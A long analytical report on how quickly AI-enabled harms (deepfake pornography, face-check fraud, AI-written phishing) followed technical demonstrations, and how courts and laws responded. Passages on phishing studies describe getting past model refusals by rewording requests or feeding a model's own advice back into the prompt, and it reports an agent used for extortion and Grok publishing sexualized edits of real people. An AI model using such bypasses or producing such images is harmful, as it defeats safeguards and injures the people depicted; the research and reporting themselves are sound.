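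In mainland China, police in Hangzhou followed up a tip in August 2022 about a man who sold face-swapped pornography of celebrities and took custom orders. In November 2023, a court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, according to *Hangzhou man sentenced for deep-fake pornography* (Quan, 2024).

In April 2023 a Quebec judge sentenced Steven Larouche to prison for making child abuse videos with AI. The case also belongs to this wave despite its date, because Larouche had swapped children's faces onto existing footage, which had been possible since 2017. News coverage at the time tended to connect the case with the new image generators.

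### Pictures from noise

The second wave came from diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a captioned picture and mix it with random noise:

noisy picture = √s × original + √(1 − s) × noise

The picture is almost clean when s is close to 1 and nearly all static when s is close to 0. The model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the added noise. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. After training on hundreds of millions of pictures, the model can start from pure static and a new caption, subtract a little of the predicted noise, and repeat this for a few dozen steps to produce a new picture.

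Researchers had made the method work well on images by June 2020. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which produced convincing pictures from text, on 6 April 2022. It kept the model on its own servers, had a waiting list and blocked requests for sexual images. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022 and published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Publishing the weights made abuse much harder to prevent. Someone with the weights can run the model on a home computer, where no company sees the requests. Stable Diffusion came with a nudity filter, but users could delete it from the code. They could also train the model further on a few photos of a person so that it would draw that person on request. Closing accounts can't stop this, because thousands of people have their own copies of the model. Some image generators were also trained on data containing child abuse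 images, according to a Stanford investigation from December 2023 that Ueda cites.

The abuse began immediately, with TechCrunch reporting in August 2022 that users of the message board 4chan were posting nude images of celebrities made with a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion. The child protection group Thorn found that realistic synthetic images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse files in the offender communities it sampled, but the share had risen steadily since August 2022. In the autumn of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal.

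The earliest school case found that drew wide attention was in Almendralejo, Spain, where families discovered in September 2023 that boys had circulated fake nudes of more than 20 girls. Students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported something similar in October. The Spanish case came 13 months after Stable Diffusion's release, but that may be the wrong starting point, because the boys used an undressing app and DeepNude had offered the same function in June 2019. Measured from then, the lag is 51 months. Schools may well have dealt with earlier cases privately.

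### The first cases over generated images

The earliest prosecution found over AI-generated images was in South Korea. A man in his forties made about 360 sexual images of children in April 2023, according to a CNN report in the AI Incident Database's *South Korea has jailed a man for using AI* (2023). Police in Busan sent him to prosecutors under arrest in July, according to Asia Business Daily's *40s Man Producing AI Child Sexual Exploitation Material*. In September, five months after he made the images, a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

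The Star's *S. Korea jails man for using AI to make sexual images* (2023) reports that the man had the program on his laptop, which suggests that the model had open weights. He had not distributed the images, so no victim or viewer is likely to have reported them. Police may have found them while investigating other illegal recordings, over which he was also charged.

Other early cases involved different tools. In May 2023 a federal jury in North Carolina convicted a psychiatrist, David Tatum, whose offenses included using a web-based AI application to alter photos of clothed minors. In May 2024, 21 months after Stable Diffusion's release, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin indicted Steven Anderegg in the American case that clearly concerns that model.

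A British court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years for offenses that included abuse images made to order, heise online's *England* reported. He used 3D modeling software with a plug-in that transferred a real child's face onto a figure, according to Olliers' *Man sentenced for artificial intelligence enabled indecent image offences*. News reports describe all of these cases as AI cases, so a count based on that label will mix technologies that became available years apart.

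The table gives the lags for both waves in months.

| Interval | Face swapping | Text-to-image models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier research to first harm | 41 (from June 2014) | 26 (from June 2020) |
| Demonstration to first harm | 12 (from November 2016) | 4 (from April 2022) |
| Easy tool to first harm | −2 (from January 2018) | 0 (from August 2022) |
| First harm to first arrest or charge | 35 (October 2020) | 11 (July 2023) |
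| First harm to first conviction | 37 (December 2020) | 13 (September 2023) |

I would not trust the apparent threefold speedup of courts between the two waves, because the offenses differ. The first arrests over face swaps involved adult celebrities, and police had to apply defamation law. The Busan case involved child abuse images, which specialized units already look for and which are often illegal merely to possess.

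Japan allows a fairer comparison because the country and the type of victim are the same in both cases. In October 2025, Tokyo police arrested a man over some 20,000 sexual images of 262 women, which he had allegedly made with generative AI. It was the first Japanese police action over celebrity deepfakes of that kind, according to The Japan Times. The arrest came 38 months after Stable Diffusion's release, and the 2020 arrests had come 35 months after the Reddit forum opened, so the lag did not shrink. This is only one pair of cases, but it suggests that the type of offense explains more of the difference in lags than any general speeding-up.

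The country matters about as much. In May 2026, a 21-year-old man received 24 months' intensive supervision for images of four young women, in New Zealand's first sentencing for sharing deepfake pornography (Higgins, 2026, *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images*). That was 65 months after the first Japanese conviction.

Several other recent "firsts" are firsts only under a particular law, so their dates don't show when courts first dealt with the harm. In April 2026 a teenager from Adelaide became the first person convicted under Australia's new federal offenses, according to OECD's *Australian Teen Convicted in Landmark Deepfake Pornography Case* (2026). ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted* describes an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in 2026 and is thought to be the first person convicted under the federal Take It Down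 Act of 2025. He had used more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models. OECD's *Two Men Arrested for Creating and Distributing AI-Generated Deepfake Pornography* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men under the act in May.

### Suing users and suing toolmakers

Victims can sue the person who made an image or the company whose software made it. The Taiwanese case shows that suing the person can be a weak deterrent. Taipei Times' *Pair to pay NT$1m to two women in deepfake porn suits* reports that a court ordered Chu and his assistant to pay two women NT$1 million. The court observed that the law offered few ways to hold platforms accountable, so a civil suit was often the only deterrent victims had. By the end of the criminal appeal, the two men had settled with at least 17 victims and paid none of them, and a lawyer for those victims told the judges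 that neither man had any assets in his name.

A company that makes an image tool is easier to find than the people who use it, and more likely to have money. The earliest suits we found against such a company are from Beijing, where two models sued a face-swap app in early 2023. The app had offered their videos as templates, and paying users could insert their own faces, according to PetaPixel's *Beijing Court Fines Face-Swap App for Infringement After Models Sue It* (2024). The Beijing Internet Court ruled for the models on 20 June 2024. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) explains that the company had infringed the models' rights in their personal information, and that hiring another firm to do the face swapping was no defense. The suits did not involve pornography. In the United States, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024.

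The largest disputes involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. Users could ask Grok to edit a photo someone had posted on X, and it published the result there. According to the ABA Journal, one complaint alleges that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days around the new year of 2026, and that between 41 and 65 percent of them were sexualized.

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, including some from her childhood, and that the company failed to take the results down after she complained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). In another case, a South Carolina woman posted a photo of herself on 2 January and the next day found Grok's version, which showed her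 in a revealing bikini. She filed a proposed class action in California 20 days later, on 23 January (Hendrix, 2026).

Nobody had to trace an anonymous user, which probably explains the speed. Grok, xAI's own system, made the picture and posted it publicly under its own name, whereas a Stable Diffusion image comes from a stranger's computer.

The suits were filed quickly, but no ruling has been found on whether xAI is liable for the images Grok generates. Most reported rulings so far concern where the cases should be heard and who may stay anonymous. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer to Texas of a suit that appears to be St. Clair's, according to *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). xAI has also asked to move the California case to Texas, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*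 reports. On 30 July a judge allowed the women in that case to remain pseudonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026).

xAI has also gone to court as a plaintiff, to stop Minnesota from enforcing a ban on undressing software. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that a judge turned the company down for a second time in September. One reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the ban's enactment to sue, which the judge took as a sign that it did not really fear irreparable harm.

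### A genuine video and a borrowed face

In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, charged the mother of a teenage cheerleader with harassment. Police said she had sent coaches deepfakes of her daughter's rivals, including a video of a girl vaping. The story drew international coverage, but specialists who watched the clip doubted that it was fake, and by May prosecutors had stopped relying on the claim. A jury convicted the woman of harassment the following year over the messages she had sent. The video probably involved no AI, but anyone who accepted the original allegation would date the appearance of deepfakes in American courts to only five months after the Japanese arrests.

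The opposite error is to miss a real deepfake because the case is about something else. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three former managers at Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary, accusing them of stealing more than $20 million. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026), an employee left in 2020, but the managers kept him on the payroll and collected his salary until May 2025.

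When the managers finally recorded the employee's departure, the personnel department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview. The managers allegedly recruited someone to impersonate him. The department then asked for a video call, and the impostor allegedly used an AI program to appear with the employee's face.

The face swap was a small part of the alleged fraud. The salary scheme had run for almost five years without one, and the managers needed it only when someone asked to see the employee. The impostor was there to stop people asking questions, not to obtain a payment as in the Arup case. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the deepfake was discovered only after the company investigated its own managers and went to prosecutors in early April 2026. The first arrest followed on 20 April, no more than about a year after the call. The charges are wire fraud, conspiracy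 and aggravated identity theft, so a search for prosecutions under deepfake laws would not find the case.

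## Automated fraud

Automated fraud is harder to date than voice cloning or deepfakes because the harm looks the same whether or not the fraudster used software. People lost money to forged invoices and romance scams long before computers could write. A victim who pays after a convincing email can't tell whether a person or a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) wrote it, and usually has no reason to wonder. Prosecutors rarely need to know either, since taking money by deception is a crime regardless of how the message was written. Evidence of automation therefore tends to come from other sources, such as an AI company's logs or a suspect who explains his methods to investigators.

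### The steps of a fraud

Most frauds involve five jobs. The offender chooses targets, writes to them, keeps up a conversation with those who answer, gets past any identity check, and moves the money out of reach. Averaged over everyone he contacts, his profit per target is

profit = p × v − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅)

where p is the chance that a target pays, v is the average payment, and the five costs belong to the five jobs. Software can raise p with a better message, or it can lower one of the costs. Suppose a gang spends $10 per target, of which writing accounts for $1 (both figures are invented). If writing becomes free, the gang saves a tenth of its costs, but it still needs as many people as before to talk to victims and launder the proceeds.

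AI reached these jobs at different times. Researchers automated the choice of targets and the writing in 2016, but amateurs had no easy way to do the same until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Offenders in China were passing face checks with animated photographs by October 2020. Apart from the disputed voice-cloning cases, the earliest example found of AI in a live conversation is from April 2023. Yicai Global (2023) reported that a man from Fuzhou transferred money after an apparent friend asked for a loan on a video call. Police said the caller was an impostor using software to swap his face and mimic the friend's voice. They intercepted part of the money at a bank but could not recover the rest, nearly 1 million yuan.

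By 2025, investment scammers were often using AI to generate thousands of different conversations, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. There is little evidence that scammers use AI for the last step, moving the money. Some of that work is still done in person. In 2025, the center received about 725 complaints about scams in which couriers collect gold from victims, with losses of $311.8 million.

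### Phishing experiments

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a link, giving up a password or paying. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, which for a long time made it too expensive to use on ordinary people.

Seymour and Tully (2016), in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, described SNAP_R, a program that automatically tailored posts to individual Twitter users. The program grouped users by how much their profiles revealed and how they interacted with followers, then picked targets who looked vulnerable or valuable. It found the words a target used most often, excluding common ones like prepositions, and gave them to a text generator as a topic. One of its two generators was a Markov model, which chooses each word from the previous word alone and so tends to produce nonsense. The other was a neural network that could use earlier parts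 of the sentence. The program posted the result, with a link, at a random minute within the hour when the target was usually most active.

In tests on 90 users, between 30 and 66 percent of the attempts succeeded. Seymour and Tully compared this with 5 to 14 percent for mass phishing and 45 percent for large manual campaigns, but those figures came from other studies, so the comparison is loose. Twitter also suited the program because posts were short and users didn't expect good grammar. An email tool shown earlier that year sent 41 messages to phishers and got two responses.

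The pair presented SNAP_R at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. McGill University (2016) noted the next day that there was no reason to think criminals were using anything similar. Hazell (2023) pointed out in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* that the program took real expertise to build and could only write simple tweets. August 2016 is therefore a demonstration date for automated phishing, not a tool date.

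Hazell's own demonstration needed far less skill. He had GPT-4 write a short script to collect the Wikipedia page of every British member of Parliament elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 turned the pages into biographies, and OpenAI's models then wrote personalized emails to more than 600 members for a fraction of a cent each. With another model, Claude, 1,000 emails would have cost $10 and taken under two hours.

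The models would refuse a request for a spear phishing email, so Hazell asked GPT-4 what makes such emails effective and put its answer into the prompt. His study is good evidence about cost, but he did not send the emails, so it provides no evidence about whether anyone would have fallen for them.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared how people responded to emails written by GPT and to emails designed by humans using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant. The human-designed emails did much better. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 101 people, recruited mostly through universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. For each person in the AI groups, a program searched the web,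 wrote a profile and composed an email. This time the AI emails did as well as those written by experts.

| Trial | Ordinary phishing, % | AI-written, % | Designed by people, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seymour and Tully, 2016 | 5–14 (other studies) | 30–66 | 45 (another study) |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 19–28 | 30–44 | 69–79 |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12 | 54 | 54 |

AI emails caught up partly because the click rate for emails written by human experts fell, from at least 69 percent in 2023 to 54 percent in 2024. The two trials used different people and different emails, so the ratio of AI to human clicks is more informative than the raw rates, and the drop doesn't mean that experts got worse. AI emails drew roughly half as many clicks as human ones in 2023 and the same number in 2024.

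The 2024 groups had only about 25 people each, so the margin of error on 54 percent is about 19 points either way. The AI could have been much better or worse than the experts without the difference showing up in the trial, but the advantage over ordinary phishing is too large to be luck. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person.

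The cost difference is more certain than the click rates. Researching a person and writing an email by hand took the team about 34 minutes, which would cost $8.50 at $15 an hour. The program did both for about four cents, roughly 200 times less. Having a person check and correct the AI's work barely changed the click rate, which was 56 percent, and took 2 minutes 41 seconds per email. Asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email" was usually enough to get past the models' refusals.

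The journal paper on this trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026, so anyone relying on journal dates would date the demonstration 18 months too late.

A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), followed in August 2026. It tested 7,700 people, starting with only an email address for each. According to the training company Phishing Tackle, personalized messages drew nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each. The sample is large enough to settle whether personalization increases clicks. But all of these trials end when the target clicks, and a criminal would still have to persuade the victim to hand over money and then hide it.

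### The earliest documented uses

The earliest plausible cases come from identity checks. Many Chinese apps ask users to nod, blink or open their mouths on camera to prove that a live person is there. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a criminal group in Shanghai bought high-definition portraits and personal data on the black market and used an app to turn the portraits into short videos of the required movements. A suspect said they had used a special phone to hijack the camera. The camera never started during the check, and the government's platform received the prepared video instead.

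The group's shell company could then issue fake tax invoices. These had a total face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), which is not the amount the group earned. Prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

ID Tech and others therefore date the scheme to 2018, but the announcement doesn't include the date when the pair first used a face video. The pair could have spent a year or two committing invoice fraud by other means. How much AI the app contained is also unclear. Easy animation from a single photo became possible only in 2019, so any videos from 2018 were probably made with simpler software that stretches parts of a picture. The harm date for the Shanghai case is best given as 2018 to January 2021.

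In a Shanghai newspaper that October, Yuan (2021) added that the people who made the videos had also helped others get into payment, security and government apps. They were criminally liable for misusing personal data, so a search for fraud convictions would miss them. In October 2020, police in Hubei province had arrested three people for a cruder version of the trick, according to Sixth Tone's *Scammers Busted Using Face GIFs to Steal From WeChat Accounts* (2020). The three persuaded children to hand over their parents' WeChat passwords, then used animated images of the parents to pass the face check. These are the earliest arrests found for this kind of fraud, though here too the software may have been simple.

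The method later became a trade, with a network in Qingdao making more than 50,000 face videos for other fraudsters to use, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). But passing the check doesn't guarantee a large profit. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used AI face-swapping to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He took 15,996 yuan (a little over $2,000) and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

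In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using automated accounts to play songs on streaming services and collect the royalties. They alleged that he began the scheme in 2017 and from about 2018 obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, which let him play each song few enough times to avoid suspicion. The indictment includes his 2017 calculation that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily plays, worth about $3,307 at half a cent per play. Prosecutors put the total royalties at more than $10 million.

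AI was used only to make the songs, and ordinary software played them. The alleged fraud inflated the services' play counts, so no one had to be persuaded, and other musicians each lost only a tiny amount. That probably helps explain why at least five and a half years passed between the first AI-made songs and the charge.

Evidence for the writing step appears later and is weaker. Hazell cites a report by the security company Darktrace, which saw a 135 percent rise in "novel social engineering attacks" on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed the rise to chatbots. The timing fits, since ChatGPT was two months old, but Darktrace inferred the cause only from the timing and the messages. Darktrace also sells protection against such attacks, and a single month's change could have many causes.

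In mid-2023, sellers on criminal forums began advertising chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which supposedly answered requests that mainstream chatbots refuse. The advertisements do not show that any buyer used these products to commit fraud. Buyers also probably did not need a special product, since it was easy to get an ordinary chatbot to write a phishing email.

AI companies can see what their users type, so their threat reports are better evidence. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites reports by OpenAI and Google of people using their models for phishing and to research victims. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 report from Anthropic. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skill used Anthropic's coding agent to break into 17 organizations in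 a month, steal their data and write ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. This was extortion, a crime closely related to fraud. Anthropic also found North Koreans with little coding ability using AI to hold engineering jobs at large American companies, which is fraud because the employer pays for skills the worker lacks.

Such reports don't cover people who run open-weight models at home, so they can show that a use had begun by a certain date but not when it started.

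### What the FBI counted

The FBI's first official count of AI-related complaints covers 2025. It appeared in an April 2026 report, the first in its series with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI did not label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

The center labeled 22,364 complaints as AI-related, or 2.2 percent of all complaints. They involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of all losses, and investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that amount. The AI-related share was far smaller in the crimes people usually associate with AI. In business email compromise, where criminals impersonate a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, complaints mentioning AI accounted for $30 million of just over $3 billion in losses, or 1 percent. Only 803 of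 191,561 phishing complaints mentioned AI.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This criterion can miss many cases, since most victims of an AI-written email will never mention AI. It can also include fraud that didn't use AI. Some swindlers promise profits from an AI trading program, and a complaint that repeats the sales pitch presumably counts, even if a person wrote every word of that pitch. Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses, so this could inflate the total substantially.

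The FBI argues that many victims don't realize AI was involved, citing the gap between $632 million and total investment losses of more than $8 billion. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most of those frauds involved no AI.

### The missing crime wave

In May 2025 the risk researcher Malcolm Murray asked where all the AI cybercrime was. Models had scored higher than the average human on coding tasks for three years, and cyber experts he surveyed in 2024 had expected large increases in crime by then. Losses were rising, but he saw no sudden jump attributable to AI.

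The FBI's annual totals support Murray. Reported losses grew fastest in 2021 (64 percent) and 2022 (49 percent), almost entirely before ChatGPT made AI writing cheap. They then grew by 21 percent in 2023, 33 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025, when they reached $20.9 billion. Growth in 2025, the year Murray asked his question, was similar to growth in the previous two years.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda had noticed the same thing in phishing. The FBI recorded no notable rise in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted rising attacks until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses cut attacks that sharply, the supply of addresses limited phishing more than the time needed to write emails did. The group still counted 1,003,924 attacks in the first quarter of 2025, according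 to *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), but the figure doesn't separate attacks that used AI.

The FBI's phishing figures are less reliable than they look. Phishing complaints fell from about 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A change in how the FBI sorts complaints or records ages seems a more plausible explanation than such a drastic change in swindlers' habits. The loss totals are less affected because they don't depend on how complaints are categorized.

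Murray considered six explanations. He thought it unlikely that AI companies' safeguards were stopping criminals, that criminals were slow to adopt AI, or that they were waiting for a better moment to use it. He found it more plausible that models did worse in messy real conditions than in tests, that they handled only some steps of an attack, and that criminals' existing methods were profitable enough.

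The last of these has the most support. The FBI reports that Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and that the organizations behind them are largely based in Southeast Asia and use trafficked people as forced labor. A gang that already forces captives to write its messages and talk to its targets has less to gain from software than a business that pays wages.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also repeat an old argument by Cormac Herley that many swindlers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most credulous people reply and the swindlers don't waste time on anyone who will see through them later. A more polished email would hurt these swindlers by drawing replies from more skeptical people. But the argument depends on conversation taking a lot of the swindler's time. Once software can chat with everyone who replies, filtering them matters less, so AI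 that converses could change fraud more than AI that writes emails has.

The claim that people overestimated AI's abilities also holds up, at least for the early years. The 2023 trial found GPT's emails clearly worse than those designed by people, and the first trial to find them equal appeared in December 2024. Five months later, in 2025, Murray wrote that models had been able to draft more convincing emails than humans for four years. The wave was hardly late if the delay is counted from the December 2024 trial.

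Hidden use of AI is the hardest explanation to weigh. Victims who don't notice that a scam used AI won't report it as an AI complaint, but they still report the money they lost. Hidden use alone therefore can't explain why total losses didn't jump, but it could if criminals used AI to replace workers instead of reaching more victims. Their costs would then fall without outsiders seeing any difference, because the public would lose about as much as before.

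Better defenses could also hide a rise in attacks. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to tell whether a company could use such a filter on its real mail.

The new evidence from 2026 mostly shows organized use in particular niches. The Qingdao network produced face videos in bulk, and the November indictment over impersonated executives alleges $129 million in losses. But in the first official count, about one complaint in 45 involved AI. The main reason the expected surge has not appeared is probably that fraudsters already had cheap, established methods. The weakness of early models probably explains much of the rest, but that reason mostly no longer applies. If losses stay on their earlier trend through 2026 and 2027, the other steps of a fraud are almost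 certainly what limits them.

### A lag of one and a half to eight and a half years

The lag from demonstration to harm depends heavily on which case counts as the first. The table gives the lag from both the Twitter tool of August 2016 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Candidate for the first harm | Date | Months from August 2016 | Months from November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
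| AI-made songs for streaming fraud (alleged) | 2018 | 17 to 28 | before release |
| Face videos in Shanghai | 2018 to January 2021 | 17 to 53 | before release |
| Rise in phishing seen by Darktrace (inferred) | January to February 2023 | 77 to 78 | 2 to 3 |
| Video call in Fuzhou | April 2023 | 80 | 5 |
| Extortion of 17 organizations | early 2025 | about 102 | about 27 |

The first two rows show the shortest lags, but they match the starting point poorly because a program that writes tweets has little to do with songs or face checks. They belong in the table only if "automated fraud" means any fraud in which software took over part of the work. For writing alone, the lag from demonstration to harm is at least six years if we accept Darktrace's inference, and about eight and a half if the evidence has to come from a company that observed the offender using its model.

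Most of that time passed before an easy tool existed. For six years, anyone who wanted to copy SNAP_R had to collect training data and build a neural network, and the resulting program would have written clumsy tweets. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the lags in the same evidence range from two months to a little over two years. A forecaster who had counted from 2016 would have seen no cases for years and might have stopped looking shortly before they appeared.

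Better searching would narrow the range for voice cloning, since an old recording or a forgotten police file could still turn up, but it would help less for AI-written messages. None of the court cases above depended on showing that a machine wrote a message, and prosecutors have little reason to investigate this when they don't have to prove it. The first person to lose money to an AI-written email may well have reported the loss, but the complaint would look like any other complaint about email fraud.

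## Laws and regulations

Courts may have been able to punish the misuse of a technology before the rule date, because an older law may already have covered the act. Fraud laws, for example, existed decades before any AI. The rule date matters much more for sexual deepfakes, because older offenses often did not cover them.

### Offenses older than the technology

American prosecutors can charge most phone and online frauds as wire fraud under a 1952 statute. The statute covers schemes to get money by lying over a phone line or network, including those that use a faked voice, whether a person or a program produces it.

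English deception offenses traditionally required a person to be deceived, so someone who fed false information to a computer might not have committed one. The Fraud Act 2006, in force from January 2007, closed this gap by covering false statements submitted to a device, even if no human ever sees them. The animated portraits that passed face checks in Shanghai were false statements of this kind, so English law covered the technique about a decade before its first known use.

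Singers also had a remedy against imitation before voice cloning existed. In 1985 Ford ran a series of 19 television commercials, according to the federal appeals judge Noonan (1988) in *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*. The advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in one, but she said she didn't do commercials. The agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backup singers, and told her to imitate Midler, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

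An existing statute did not help Midler challenge a Ford commercial that imitated her voice, because the commercial used neither her name nor her actual voice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Speaker Must Be a Voice, Not an Echo*. The trial judge compared Ford's behavior to that of "the average thief" but found no law against it. On 22 June 1988 the appeals court disagreed and extended an old, judge-made privacy claim, which protected names and likenesses from commercial use, to cover deliberate imitation of a voice. Midler won $400,000, and Tom Waits won a similar case against the snack company Frito-Lay in 1992, according to a University of Oregon *J385* course page.

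A famous singer whose cloned voice was used in a commercial would therefore have had a claim 28 years before Adobe demonstrated VoCo. But the court limited its ruling to the distinctive, widely known voice of a professional singer, imitated to sell a product. The ruling applies poorly to Bev Standing, the voice actor who sued TikTok, because the millions of people who heard her didn't know who she was, and it doesn't apply at all to a grandson whose voice a swindler clones.

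### A borrowed body

For sexual deepfakes, the problem was often how the law defined the images it covered. Virginia's revenge-porn law had much the same weakness as Japan's. Code of Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2014) already covered images "created by any means whatsoever", but the image had to depict "another person" who was nude or partly undressed. A defendant could argue that the woman whose face he had used was not nude in the picture.

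Virginia's legislators fixed this by adding one sentence. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019), "another person" includes anyone whose image was used to make or alter the picture, as long as they are recognizable. The change took effect on 1 July 2019 (Williams Mullen, *Virginia Takes First Step to Address “Deep Fake” Images and Video*, 2019), about 19 months after the first press report on the Reddit videos. It is the earliest rule found for sexual deepfakes. It does not mention AI, and TechSpot noted that it also covers simple Photoshop edits. Offenders face up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,500.

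The Virginia offense requires an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. This requirement fits an ex-partner better than the Reddit users, who could say they posted the videos for other fans and never expected the actress to see them. The law also exempts internet services from responsibility for what their users post.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery", meaning a computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person. For an adult victim, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent and had not voluntarily exposed what is depicted in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. They must also show that the publisher intended harm or that harm resulted. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is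 also a crime.

The federal definition covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic image, so an obvious fake might escape this law, as it might Japanese defamation law. Many of the crude face swaps of 2017 would probably not have qualified. The Act also covers publishing forgeries and threatening to publish them, but not making them, so prosecutors would need another law for a case like the one in Busan, where the man kept his images to himself.

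Since 31 January 2024, it has been an offense in England and Wales to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, even if the image is fake. Parliament passed a law against creating such fakes in June 2025, but ministers did not bring that offense into force until February 2026, a few weeks after the uproar over Grok's edited photos. Ministers also promised to ban nudification tools.

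The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans a general image generator, even one built for another purpose, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes and its maker has not added reasonable safeguards. The same rules apply to child abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

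The ban is narrower for users because it applies only to "deployers", a term that under the EU's AI Act excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes fakes for personal use can be prosecuted only under national criminal law, if at all. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing manipulated sexual images a crime.

Minnesota's 2026 ban on undressing software is the most contested of the new American measures. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun the apps and their users, but argues that the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. A judge has twice refused to suspend it, but was deciding whether xAI needed urgent relief, not whether the ban is valid.

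### Robocalls and singers

On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, released *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which covers cloned voices. It took effect that day, 18 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The FCC had already opened its inquiry on 16 November 2023, two months before the calls.

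The FCC's ruling on cloned voices, the best-known American rule on the subject, interprets the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. Calls using cloned voices therefore already required the recipient's consent before the ruling. No one who commented on the question disagreed.

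*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's alert, explains that AI robocalls remain legal, subject to the same restrictions as recorded messages. It appeared the day after headlines said the FCC had made the calls illegal. Even the $6 million fine against Steven Kramer, who arranged the New Hampshire calls, was based on another older law, which forbids falsifying caller ID.

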